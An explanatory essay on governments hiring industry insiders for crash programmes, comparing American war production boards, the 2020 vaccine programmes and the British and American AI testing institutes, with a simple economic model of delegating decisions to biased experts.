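# Hiring experts from the industry being overseen in emergency government programmes

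## Why governments in a hurry hire from industry

A crash programme is a government effort to reach in months a technical goal that would normally take years. The United States ran one in each world war to turn civilian factories over to munitions. In 2020 Britain and the United States each ran one to get Covid-19 vaccines, and since 2023 both have set up public bodies, almost from nothing, to test the most capable AI models. All of these efforts needed people who understood the industry, and many such people worked for the firms the government was about to buy from, direct or judge. An insider is someone who joins the government from such a firm. Insiders know things that officials do not, but they may also have a conflict of interest, which is a private stake, such as shares, a salary or a job to return to, that their official decisions could affect.

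Much of what insiders know exists only inside firms. Nobody can learn to make hundreds of millions of vaccine doses from a published paper on how the vaccine works, and the people who have done it mostly work for drug companies. The same is true of converting a car plant to make aircraft engines, or of training a large AI model and finding out what it can do. The New York Times, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reported that researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute do not receive information about how companies train the leading models, but a recruit who once helped to train such models at least knows what to ask.

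American war production in early 1942 shows some of the harm that ignorance can do. Locomotive works switched to building tanks, and the officials in charge of tanks did not know that the country needed locomotives more. Truck plants switched to aircraft, and trucks later ran short. Business executives already held many of the senior production posts in Washington by then, so the episode also shows a limit of hiring from industry. Someone who knows one industry thoroughly may know little about what the rest of the economy needs from it.

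Recruitment also takes time, partly because of the government's own rules, which it can change. In March 1942 the US Civil Service Commission made all new federal appointments "war service" appointments, which agencies could make under much quicker rules. But changing the rules can't shorten the years it takes to train an experienced production engineer, and pay is a further obstacle. According to the New York Times, staff below the senior leadership at the AI Security Institute can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many of them had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

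### Four ways in

Governments have brought in insiders under four arrangements. In the oldest one covered here, an executive works for the government unpaid or for a token salary. The American version was the dollar-a-year man, whose private employer usually kept paying his real salary. Kaufman and Schweikart (2022), in *U.S. Mobilization for World War I*, trace the name to the industry committees that the Wall Street investor Bernard Baruch organised to help the government plan for war. The dollar was a legal way around federal laws on unpaid service and outside pay. In the second arrangement, an employer lends the government a worker, called a secondee, and expects that person back. In the third, a contractor sells services to the government without becoming an official. This matters in the United States, where conflict-of-interest law binds even a temporary official, known as a special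 government employee, but not a contractor. In the fourth, someone leaves a firm and takes a government job.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Does a job wait at the old firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid or token-pay executive | Usually the old firm; the government pays a dollar or nothing | The government can end the public post but not the private job | Usually |
| Secondee | The employer, often with repayment from the government | The government can send the person back; only the employer can end the job | Yes, by design |
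| Contractor | The government, through a fee | The government, on the contract's terms | It varies |
| Former employee hired outright | The government, through a salary | The government | No, though the firm or a rival may hire the person later |

Dismissal is a weak threat to executives and secondees because they would lose a public post but keep their living. This makes them harder to bully but also harder to control. Former employees depend on the government for a salary, but they may still have ties to industry. Some keep shares, and many will go back. This movement in both directions between government and industry is known as the revolving door.

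### The American production boards

President Woodrow Wilson set up the War Industries Board on 28 July 1917, less than four months after the United States entered the First World War. It replaced the General Munitions Board, which had failed to get the Army and Navy to coordinate their buying. The new board had five civilian members and one from each service, and at first it had no executive power. Its first chairman, F. A. Scott, broke down under the strain, and the second, Daniel Willard, resigned because he thought the board lacked authority. In March 1918 Wilson made Bernard Baruch chairman and gave him powers to set priorities, requisition supplies and commandeer plants, while a separate committee fixed prices. Baruch could now cut off an uncooperative manufacturer's materials, but Benjamin Beede notes in the encyclopedia *1914-1918-online* that in practice he had to negotiate with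 large industries such as steel and motor vehicles. Kaufman and Schweikart call the board highly effective, whereas Beede says it never coordinated the economy as fully as its backers had hoped. It closed within weeks of the armistice.

The War Production Board (WPB) was much larger. President Franklin Roosevelt created it in January 1942 to succeed the Office of Production Management (OPM), and it kept most of OPM's people. The board itself only advised, and the powers over industry, raw materials and priorities belonged to Donald Nelson, until recently an executive of the retailer Sears, Roebuck. During the war the WPB issued about 400 orders against using scarce materials in particular goods, such as chrome in car trim or baby carriages, and about 350 that limited or stopped the manufacture of particular articles. In June 1942 manufacturers were sending in as many as 130,000 applications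 a week for priority in obtaining materials, and the WPB required some 30,000 metal-using plants to file accounts of what they made, held and needed. Many of the officials who judged these applications and accounts came from the industries that had sent them. Nelson openly defended hiring them. Time magazine reported the view that dollar-a-year men were essential to the work, even while they were "still drawing industry's thousands".

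### The vaccine programmes

The British government set up the Vaccine Taskforce (VTF) in April 2020 as a joint unit of its business and health departments. It aimed to secure vaccines for the British population, provide for their distribution abroad, and build up vaccine manufacturing at home. The UK government's *VTF objectives and membership of the steering group* describes the staff as a mix of civil servants, secondees from industry and contractors, 270 people in all by September 2021. That figure doesn't show how many insiders made the early choices, because it combines all three groups and dates from more than a year after the first purchases. Insiders did hold senior posts. Kate Bingham, a life sciences venture capitalist, chaired the VTF without pay in 2020, and Sir Richard Sykes, a former chairman of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, later held the same post. But ministers decided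 on every supply contract and major investment, and civil servants ran day-to-day procurement. The unit closed in October 2022.

Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, began in May 2020 under the health and defence departments. Its goal was 300 million doses by January 2021, and to save time it paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Two men led it. General Gustave Perna, an Army logistician, ran operations. Moncef Slaoui, who had headed vaccines at GlaxoSmithKline, was chief adviser and worked as a contractor rather than an official. The programme thus drew its scientific expertise from industry, while the Army, which was already part of the government, supplied much of its logistics.

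### The AI institutes

The AI institutes deal with frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable AI models. Britain's institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it as the AI Safety Institute that November, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its researchers test models before and after release, mainly to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons.

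The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* reports growth "from dozens to hundreds" in about two years, a count that probably includes policy and operations staff. AISI describes itself as a startup inside government, and former lab employees have held its top technical posts. Jade Leung, long its chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Ian Hogarth, the chair, is a technology investor who sold a stake in Anthropic after joining.

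General management has gone to people with government careers. Adam Beaumont, interim director until August 2026, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ and returned there. His successor, Henry de Zoete, founded a startup but was also a long-standing government adviser who helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Leung gave up the full-time technical post at the end of September and became vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). As of December 2026, former lab staff are prominent in the institute's science, but its director did not come from a lab.

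The American body is far smaller and has had more trouble. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by autumn 2026 its official name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In December 2025 NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed several ways to work there, including federal jobs and guest-researcher arrangements. By the end of September 2026 none of the six teams listed on NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* was hiring.

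The Commerce Department tried once in 2026 to put a former lab researcher in charge of CAISI. In April it chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, but replaced Burns with Chris Fall during the onboarding, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Burns had lasted four days and that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. If they are right, an insider can lose a post over a past employer for reasons that have little to do with favouritism. Fall resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House has also begun to receive informal reports from the centre's staff.

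### Buyer, allocator, tester, regulator

"Regulated industry" is a loose term for the industries these programmes hired from, because regulating is only one of at least four roles a state can play towards an industry. As a buyer, it chooses what to order, from whom and at what price. As an allocator, it decides which firms get scarce goods, such as steel, and in what order. As a tester, it examines products and reports what it finds. Only as a regulator can it make binding rules, refuse permission to sell or punish a breach.

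The WPB was mainly an allocator, and Nelson deliberately kept it that way. The board had the legal power to take over military contracting, but he left that with the Army, the Navy and the other buying agencies. He told the Senate's Truman Committee, which was investigating the war programme, that the kind of men the board needed could not have held contracting power without exposing themselves to great criticism. The conflict of interest therefore helped determine what the agency did as well as whom it could employ. The vaccine programmes, by contrast, were buyers and investors. Drug companies are heavily regulated, but in both countries separate medicines regulators, outside the units that the insiders had joined, held the power to approve a vaccine.

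AISI tests AI models but has no regulatory power. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that when a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether it would get binding functions, the minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. AISI also needs the companies' consent to access their models. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. By September the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements too. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, its remit includes serving as industry's main point of contact in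 government and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. An insider at a testing body cannot steer a contract to a former employer, but a lenient finding may be as valuable to the company.

Views differ on what role industry insiders should have when a government is in a hurry. One is that the government should put them in charge, because nobody else can make sound technical decisions fast enough and delay would do more harm than some favouritism. Another is that it should use their knowledge under strict rules that require them to sell conflicting stakes, stand aside from decisions that affect their old firms and leave the final say to officials with nothing to gain. A third is that the government should build and keep its own expertise, because a state that has to rely on an industry's judgement in every emergency risks regulatory capture, in which the industry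 steers public decisions to its own advantage, with or without corruption.

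## The case for putting insiders in charge

On 28 January 1942, less than two weeks after he took over American war production, Donald Nelson told the Senate's Truman Committee that it was hampering him. He complained that its criticism of the dollar-a-year men was frightening businessmen whom the war effort badly needed. According to a press caption from that day, the Truman Library's *Donald M. Nelson and Senator Harry S. Truman* (1942), Nelson said he had to have such men because their knowledge of business was essential.

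Few career civil servants had ever run a factory. Nelson could have asked executives to become salaried officials, but the pay was an obstacle. The top salary at the National Defense Advisory Commission, an earlier agency that employed both salaried officials and executives paid by their companies, was $9,000, according to Time's *PROCUREMENT*. A senior executive who accepted that might have lost most of his income for a job that could end whenever the war did. If his company kept paying him, he could start at once, although critics worried about the private salary. Nelson's complaint about the committee is harder to assess, because executives who stayed at home for fear of a senator's questions left little record. The same complaint could also be made about almost any public scrutiny of insiders.

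Bingham, the first chair of Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, made the case more fully in her 2021 Romanes Lecture at Oxford, *From Wartime to Peacetime*. She said the government could not have bought vaccines well by itself. Its chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, happened to have worked in drug research and saw early that Whitehall lacked the skills to develop and buy unproven vaccines. He proposed a taskforce to bring those skills in, and the prime minister agreed to let outsiders lead it.

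Bingham points out that fewer than a tenth of civil servants on the fast-track scheme had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and that the scheme's specialist stream for those subjects took only 20 people a year. She found only three permanent secretaries, the officials who run departments, with a degree in one of them. Degrees are a rough measure of the missing expertise, though, because a physics graduate who had spent twenty years in Whitehall would not have known how to scale up vaccine production either.

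Bingham said that very few people in government had the knowledge to "assess, support or indeed challenge our work". She meant this as a criticism of Whitehall, but it is also a reason to worry about the taskforce, because a team that nobody can challenge may make a bad or self-interested choice without anyone noticing.

Bingham also blamed the civil service's incentives, which rewarded officials for following procedure. Officials often responded to her team's unconventional proposals by worrying about what a parliamentary committee might later say. An industry insider with another career to return to has less to fear from such an inquiry. If she is right, insiders would speed up a crash programme even where officials knew as much as they did, because insiders can take risks that would damage an official's career.

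Lab researchers join Britain's AI Security Institute for different reasons. The institute describes itself as a startup, which suggests to recruits that they will keep some of the freedom and pace of a young company. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that he left industry for the institute in April 2024 because he thought AI safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that governments needed to understand the risks to help companies coordinate on safer choices. He also expected to achieve more in technical work close to policy, which was shorter of senior researchers than the labs' own safety teams. He asked many people for advice, and all but one agreed with him.

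Irving was writing to attract applicants, and he argues for joining the institute, not for letting former lab staff run it. His argument is also in tension with Nelson's. Nelson thought he could get the people he needed only if their companies kept paying them, whereas Irving left his company because the government offered work he valued more. Such moves may be more common in AI safety, where many researchers worry about what their own industry is building, than they were among the managers of American steel mills.

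### Four premises

Taken together, Nelson, Bingham and Irving supply most of the material for a general argument. It has four premises:

1. The knowledge that a crash programme needs is largely tacit, meaning that people acquire it by practice and cannot easily write it down, and most of those people work for firms.
2. Delay does more harm than an insider's bias.
3. Insiders can judge what firms tell the government, and firms will listen to them.
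4. In an emergency, insiders and their firms want what the public wants.

Bingham's taskforce illustrates tacit knowledge. Before it knew which vaccines would work, it bought vials, stoppers, glass tubing for making more vials, and even the sand for making the glass. Someone who has put a vaccine into production knows that a shortage of glass can hold up everything else. Hiring such a person only as an adviser, with officials keeping the decisions, might not have been enough. An adviser mostly answers the questions that officials ask, and an official who has never filled a vial would not think to ask about sand. Bingham said that without expertise it is difficult "even to frame the right question". This is a strong reason to have insiders present when a government draws up its plans, but a weaker reason to let them choose between suppliers, because by then the question is clear to everyone.

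The harm from delay is easiest to see in the vaccine case. British output was about £2.2 trillion in 2019, so the 10% fall in 2020 that Bingham cites amounted to roughly £600 million a day. A programme that ended the slump two days sooner would have covered the £900 million that ministers committed upfront to build a portfolio of vaccines, before counting any lives saved. If insiders do save time, which is a separate question, a contract that somewhat favours an insider's old firm looks cheap by comparison.

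But bias can cause delay too. An insider who overrates a familiar technology may lead the government to back the wrong one, and the months lost do as much harm as any others. The taskforce guarded against this by backing several kinds of vaccine and several manufacturers, so that one bad choice would waste some money but would not make the programme fail. That works for a buyer with plenty of money, but the War Production Board could not do it so freely, because sending steel to one plant left less for the others.

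Knowing the firms helped the taskforce choose vaccines quickly, and may have helped it choose well. Bingham's team, which had spent decades in the industry, cut a field of more than 190 candidates to a shortlist within about six weeks. It eventually picked seven, all of which, she said, proved safe and effective. Since more than 95% of vaccine projects had failed in the past, this may reflect remarkable judgement, or Covid-19 may have been an easier target than anyone expected, in which case less expert buyers might have done well too. Bingham herself pointed out that the virus mutated slowly, which gave vaccine developers a better chance.

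The team's existing knowledge of what sellers wanted is better evidence, although officials could have learned the same things. Britain planned at first to vaccinate about 30 million people and could not outbid the United States or the European Union, so Bingham and her colleagues decided to make it the most attractive customer. They paid for manufacturing capacity in advance and set up a register through which more than 500,000 people agreed to hear about clinical trials. Finding volunteers often delays drug trials, so the register gave companies short of time a reason to work with a small buyer.

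The same closeness can make an insider too trusting. Bingham spoke of a high degree of mutual trust between her team and the companies, and a buyer who trusts sellers may stop checking what they say. She replied, in effect, that suspicion without knowledge is also harmful. She said officials tended to see companies as out to rip off the taxpayer and could not tell a firm that wanted easy public money from one with something valuable to offer.

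Bingham's example was a North American company that could make vaccines from plants in about six weeks. The taskforce introduced it to a British partner and the two agreed outline terms, but officials insisted on normal procurement rules and asked for thousands of forms, and the deal collapsed. The story shows that routine checks can stop an urgent project. Whether this one was worth pursuing depends on Bingham's own opinion of the technology, which by her account almost nobody in Whitehall could test.

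The remaining claim, that an emergency brings everyone's interests together, is partly true. Time wrote of American businessmen leaving comfortable jobs to work harder in Washington for a dollar, and AstraZeneca agreed to develop the Oxford vaccine without profit. But people who share a goal can still disagree about who gets the contract, at what price, and who pays if the plan changes. The British government and the French company Valneva both wanted vaccines quickly. Valneva agreed to supply Britain and, with the government's encouragement, began a new plant in Scotland. The government later cancelled the contract and alleged a breach. Bingham thought the allegation was a way to avoid paying costs that the company had run up at the government's request.

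The claim is weakest for AI, because competition between the companies is a large part of the danger. Irving wrote that most people at the labs mean well, but that the market puts them under "constant pressure to prioritise speed over caution". A defender of insiders can reply that the pressure is on companies, so a researcher who leaves one can escape it. This fits Irving's own case, since he had been uneasy doing safety work that might also speed up AI and was relieved to stop. But the reply applies only to people who have really left, not to an executive whose company still pays him and expects him back, which was the arrangement Nelson was defending.

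### What a biased expert costs

Economists have a simple model of an official's choice between making a decision and handing it to a biased expert. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much the official can learn from the expert's advice. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein compared taking that advice with letting the expert decide.

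Suppose an official has to choose the size of an order, and the right size is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss from a mistake is the square of the error, so an error twice as large does four times the harm. An official who knows nothing more about the right size does best to order 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

The expert knows the right size for the order but wants one that is larger by an amount b, the expert's bias, perhaps because a former employer would fill it. If the expert decides, every order is too large by b, and the loss is b squared. Handing over the decision is therefore better than guessing without the expert's information when b squared is less than 1/12, the loss from guessing, or when b is below about 0.29. A bias of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01, less than an eighth of the loss from guessing, but a bias of 0.3 gives a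 loss of 0.09, and the official would do better to guess.

An official who keeps the decision and asks the expert for the right figure can rely on only a rough answer. If the official believed any exact figure the expert gave, the expert would have a reason to inflate it. The official knows this and marks the figure down, and the expert knows that too, so no exact figure is believable.

With a bias of 0.1, the best the two can do is have the expert report either "small" or "large", with the dividing line at 0.3. When the expert reports "small", the official knows that the right order lies between 0 and 0.3 and picks the middle, 0.15. When the expert reports "large", the official picks 0.65. The line has to be at 0.3 because, if the right order is exactly 0.3, the expert wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so lying gains nothing. The average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about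 0.031, three times the loss from letting the expert decide.

| Expert's bias (b) | Loss if the expert decides | Loss if the expert only advises, at best | Loss if the official guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Once the bias reaches 0.25, advice is worthless, because the expert would report "large" whatever the truth. Dessein showed that in this version of the model, letting the expert decide is better than relying on advice whenever the advice is of any use. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the official worse off than handing over the decision completely, unless the two sides' interests are very far apart. By that reasoning, British ministers gained little by keeping final approval of vaccine contracts. But the official in the model cares only about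 the size of the order, whereas ministers also had to answer to Parliament for the money.

So far the official has had no chance to learn, but suppose that some months of study would cut the official's own average loss from 0.083 to 0.02. The expert would then be worth putting in charge only if b squared were below 0.02, which means a bias below about 0.14. In both cases, the expert should decide when the expert's bias is smaller than the official's own typical error. Study reduces that error, so it also reduces the bias a government should accept.

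However, officials need time to study, and delay does harm in an emergency. An expert with a bias of 0.2 produces a loss of 0.04, twice that of an official who has studied. If waiting for the official to study adds a loss of more than 0.02, the biased expert is still the better choice. In principle, someone could use this comparison to check the claim that delay does more harm than bias. It also suggests that the case for insider control weakens as a programme gets older. In the spring of 2020, officials knew little about buying unproven vaccines and every week mattered. Bingham left after about seven months. But the War Production Board lasted nearly four years, and Britain's AI institute is already more than three years old, which is plenty of time for officials to study.

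### What the model leaves out

The official in the model knows exactly how biased the expert is, which no real official does. This uncertainty makes delegation riskier, because large biases do disproportionate harm. Suppose an expert's bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. The average bias is 0.25, which is under the limit of 0.29, but the average loss is half of 0.01 plus half of 0.16, or 0.085, which is slightly worse than guessing. A government that cannot tell a mildly biased insider from a strongly biased one may therefore do better to put neither in charge, even if most insiders are honest.

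The model also covers only one decision, while the people who ran these programmes made hundreds. Repetition could help, since an expert who wants to keep the job or a good reputation has a reason to behave well. But it could also let small favours add up. One order that is a tenth too large does little harm, but a long run of them to the same company could push its competitors out of the business and leave the government with fewer suppliers. Officials may also never learn to make such decisions if the expert always makes them.

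Experts also help decide what a public body investigates, and this may be the most serious gap. When Irving was thinking of joining the AI institute, he asked what he would work on, since others were already handling model testing. Someone asked what he thought, and he wrote a long list on a whiteboard. He later spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, for the danger of people losing control of AI. That may well have been an excellent use of his time, but the choice of what to investigate matters at least as much as any single finding, and here a recruit from industry had a large part in making it.

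The dispute over Valneva was also partly about what the government was trying to achieve. Bingham thought ministers may have cancelled the contract because Britain already had enough vaccine, even for boosters. She considered this too narrow. The prime minister had told her to secure vaccines for Britain "and abroad", and she took those last two words very seriously. Valneva's vaccine could have gone to poorer countries without elaborate refrigeration, and its plant could have made other vaccines in a later pandemic. Her industry experience made her a better judge than most ministers of what the plant could do, but it gave her no special authority on how much Britain should spend to protect other countries, or to protect itself against a disease that did not yet exist.

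## The case for using insiders under strict rules

People who want strict rules accept that an emergency programme needs insiders. But the person who knows best what a factory can produce may be the wrong person to decide whether the government should pay for it. They therefore want insiders to advise, and someone with nothing to gain to make any decision that affects an insider's own firm or trade. Congress put a version of this principle into law in 1917, and critics of industry appointments returned to it in 1942 and 2020.

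### The laws of 1917

Before the United States entered the First World War, Congress gave industry a purely advisory role in war planning. In August 1916 it created the Council of National Defense, made up of cabinet secretaries and advised by a commission of up to seven people. Under the U.S. Code's *Advisory commission* (2023), each member had to have special knowledge of an industry, a public utility or a natural resource, or be specially qualified in some other way. Members received expenses but no pay. A companion section, *Rules and regulations; subordinate bodies and committees*, provided for them to share their knowledge "in conference and report", but neither section gave them the power to buy anything.

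Committees soon multiplied around the commission. In its first annual report, the Council of National Defense (1918) listed one on coal production and others from the Chamber of Commerce. Some did practical work as well as giving advice. According to the *Handbook of Economic Agencies of the War of 1917*, a committee of accountants examined contracts and supplied accountants for the building of army camps. Accountants had little to gain from the price of timber, but steelmakers who advised the government on steel were in effect advising their own customer.

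In March 1917 Congress banned officials from taking a salary for government work from anyone except the government. It enacted a new version of the ban in 1948 and replaced that in 1962, according to the U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 1914* (2021). Under the present text, *Salary of Government officials and employees payable only by United States*, an official who accepts private pay "as compensation for his services" to the government commits an offence, and so does the company that pays it.

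Under the dollar-a-year arrangement, the government paid an executive a dollar a year while his company kept him on its payroll. The law banned private pay for government work, so the company could not top up his federal salary, but it could claim to be paying him for his old post. That claim was rather strained when he spent all his time in Washington. The government paid the dollar because a separate law barred it from accepting free labour, and a man with a salary of any size was not a volunteer. Congress has since exempted unpaid officials and special government employees from the ban on private pay, so they no longer need to rely on that claim.

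The Lever Act of 10 August 1917, which gave President Wilson control over food and fuel, did more to limit what insiders could do. Section 2 allowed the president to accept anyone's services without pay (U.S. Congress, 1917), so volunteers for this work did not need to be paid even a dollar. Section 3 set conditions for paid and voluntary agents of the United States, including advisers, and applied to government contracts for goods or services of any kind.

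An adviser had an interest in a contract if he stood to profit from it or was an officer or shareholder of a company that was party to it. He could not press a contracting officer to sign the contract or take part in awarding it. He, or a committee he sat on, could recommend it to a government board only after he had disclosed his interest fully and in writing. A wilful breach carried up to five years in prison, compared with a maximum of two years for hoarding food under the same act.

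These conditions made the industry committees hard to keep, since many of their members were officers of the companies that would fill the orders. Over the following months the government split the committees' two jobs between separate bodies. Each industry, with help from the Chamber of Commerce, chose its own war service committee to represent the trade openly. The War Industries Board set up commodity sections to act for the government. Each section was responsible for a material or a group of products, and its staff worked for the board.

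The split made clear whom each person was working for, but many of the people in the commodity sections were businessmen too, so the government's side still shared industry's habits of thought. Cuff (1967), in *A “Dollar-a-Year Man” in Government*, studied George Peek, a farm-machinery executive who served on the board, and found that business and government had each learned from the other.

### The Truman Committee's complaint

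In the next war the Office of Production Management (OPM) kept this principle for committees but relaxed it for executives. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Council of the Office of Production Management* (1946) record both decisions. On 21 January 1941 the council approved a procedure under which the priority committees for each group of commodities would only advise OPM's operating executives. On 31 January it considered a letter in which John Biggers, OPM's director of production, pointed out his continuing relationship with the glassmaker Libbey-Owens-Ford. The council concluded that it was "necessary and desirable" for staff to keep their company ties and pay, so the executive a committee advised could still be on an industry payroll.

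The Senate created the Truman Committee that March with seven members and $15,000 for staff and inquiries, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*. Truman, who had once owned a small business, worried that defence contracts would make big companies bigger. The 288-page *Investigation of national defense program* (Truman, 1942) contains the committee's findings of January 1942 and reprints three earlier reports. Two Trotskyist writers, Glotzer in *The Truman and Vinson Reports* (1942) and Howe in *What the Truman Report Revealed* (1942), quoted the committee's passages on dollar-a-year men at length because they thought the senators had proved the case against capitalism.

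The senators mainly criticised the dollar-a-year men for their habits of thought, more than for theft. These men had to approve every important contract, so contracts had to fit "their theories of business". Because they came from the largest companies, they believed only large companies could do the work and there was no time to consider small ones. They also thought it unreasonable to make metal producers build capacity that might stand idle after the war, or to make manufacturers convert plants that were earning good money from civilian sales. The committee said they "subconsciously" reflected conclusions they had reached as managers.

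Some of the committee's figures support this better than others. The committee complained that 19 favoured manufacturers had received most of the aircraft orders and loans while dozens of other companies could get no substantial contract. A prejudice for size could explain that, but so could a sound judgement that few companies could build warplanes. The historian Alonzo Hamby, quoted by the U.S. Senate Historical Office, thought that an efficient war effort based on tens of thousands of small enterprises "was never feasible".

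The committee also reported that Ford, Chrysler and General Motors had made about $431 million in the first nine months of 1941, against $408 million in 1940 and $296 million in 1939. It used these figures to answer manufacturers who said that taxes left no real profit in defence work, but they are little evidence of favouritism in Washington. OPM's minutes are better evidence. In January 1941 its council agreed not to recommend any general cut in car production for the first half of the year. William Knudsen, OPM's director general, had been president of General Motors, which fits the committee's theory. But the secretaries of war and the navy were at the same meeting, and neither came from the car industry.

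The committee proposed only that the government pay dollar-a-year men itself and that they cut their financial ties to their companies. Howe replied that this would change very little because, by the committee's own account, such men "naturally expect to be employed in the future" by the same class of company. Glotzer added that if the problem was opinions formed over a career, changing who paid the men would not change those opinions. Both were right that the remedy addressed only part of the problem the committee had described. Still, a government can stop a company from paying these men far more easily than it can change their habits, and they may find it easier to question old opinions once their income no longer depends on them.

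Nelson refused. He thought government salaries of about $10,000 were too low to attract such men, so he kept them on and let them keep their private pay. The committee gave way in practice. It had no power to run the War Production Board, and Truman thought of it as a "benevolent policeman" that investigated and published. Nelson had left contracting to the Army and the Navy, so his executives did not award contracts, but they still decided who got scarce materials. *Defensive War*, part of an official history, records that the move from the Office of Production Management to the new board ended a vigorous campaign to bring small manufacturers into munitions work.

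The committee did not withdraw its criticism, however. In June 1942, after a board official named Robert Guthrie had resigned in protest, it concluded that these men could not shake off a "subconscious gravitation to their own industries", a phrase the U.S. Senate Historical Office quotes. Time's *The Pain and the Necessity* quoted this alongside a remark The Economist had made in March about British businessmen in government posts. The Economist thought that a man who has spent his life in a trade will see "the pain more clearly than the necessity" when the government has to disrupt it.

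### The same demand in 2020

Critics of Operation Warp Speed asked for less than Truman had. The consumer group Public Citizen and a campaign called Lower Drug Prices Now objected that Slaoui, as a contractor, escaped the conflict-of-interest code. Public Citizen's *Vaccine Czar Should Be Subject to Conflict of Interest Code* sets out their request that the health department's inspector general and the Office of Government Ethics determine whether Slaoui was in fact a special government employee. They argued that someone who leads a government programme or instructs its employees, under the supervision of senior officials, generally counts as an employee, and that a contract should not change that.

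The campaigners accused the administration of cronyism, but their complaint did not ask the government to dismiss Slaoui or keep drug-industry experts out. They proposed making him a special government employee. People with that status may keep outside pay and face lighter ethics rules than permanent staff, whereas Truman's remedy would have required a break with private employers. Slaoui would mainly have had to disclose his investments and either sell the conflicting ones or stay out of decisions that affected them.

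### When only one person knows

The laws of 1917, the Truman Committee's proposal and the complaint of 2020 rest on three beliefs: that stakes and habits sway even honest people, that a government can separate advice from decisions, and that the trust protected by rules is worth more than the burden they impose. These beliefs are easy to accept when a dozen companies make the same product and a dozen experts understand it. They are harder to accept when a vaccine needs a purified fat that only one company produces, and one of its engineers is the only person who knows how to make more. The government can pay the company to enlarge its plant or pay a second company to learn the process, and the engineer says that enlarging the plant will be much faster.

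The engineer may be honest and right, but anyone who has spent ten years fixing problems at one plant is likely to think its remaining problems solvable and a newcomer's problems serious. The government can ask the engineer to sell shares and can replace the company's salary with its own, but it cannot undo the effect of those ten years. Howe's objection is also stronger here than it was in 1942, because a steel executive who offended one company could go to another, while this engineer has nowhere else to practise the trade. The belief about stakes and habits still holds in this example, but the usual remedies deal with only part of the problem.

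Letting experts advise while officials decide can make sense when the official does not know the expert's bias. The economic model in the previous section favoured handing over the decision, but only for an official who knew that bias. The separation may still fail in practice, because an official who cannot check the engineer's estimate will probably just sign what the engineer recommends.

In a variant of the earlier example, the expert's bias is still equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, but the expert can only advise, by reporting "small" or "large". An expert with a bias of 0.4 always reports "large", while one with a bias of 0.1 reports "small" when the right order is below about 0.23. The official can therefore trust "small" completely and order about 0.12. On hearing "large", the official orders 0.55, only slightly more than the 0.5 that would be best without advice.

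| Expert's bias | Average loss if the expert decides | Average loss if the expert only advises |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (0.1) | 0.010 | 0.042 |
| Strong (0.4) | 0.160 | 0.086 |
| Unknown, either equally likely | 0.085 | 0.064 |

Guessing without advice gives a loss of 0.083, so here advice alone is better than guessing or handing over the decision. Limiting the expert to advice wastes much of what a good expert knows, but it avoids the worst that a bad one could do. If the official were fairly sure that the bias was mild, handing over the decision would again be better.

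The model also implies a way to weigh the engineer's advice. If the engineer says that a second company could learn the process in four months, the official can rely on that estimate because it goes against the employer's interest. If the estimate is two years, the official should look for other evidence. A chemical engineer from another industry could not design the process but could ask why each step takes so long. The official can also negotiate a penalty for late delivery without understanding any chemistry. The official can separate the engineer's advice from the decision, but only as far as someone other than the engineer can test that advice.

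Whether rules do less harm than lost trust depends on the rules. A rule that kept the engineer out of every discussion of the company would remove the only person who understood the problem. Truman's remedy might do the same if the engineer refused to resign. Patients might trust a vaccine programme more for having such a rule, but they would wait longer for the vaccine. The Lever Act's approach would do much less harm here. The engineer could stay with the company, disclose every interest in writing and recommend to a government board that the plant be enlarged, as long as somebody else dealt with the contracting officer and made the award.

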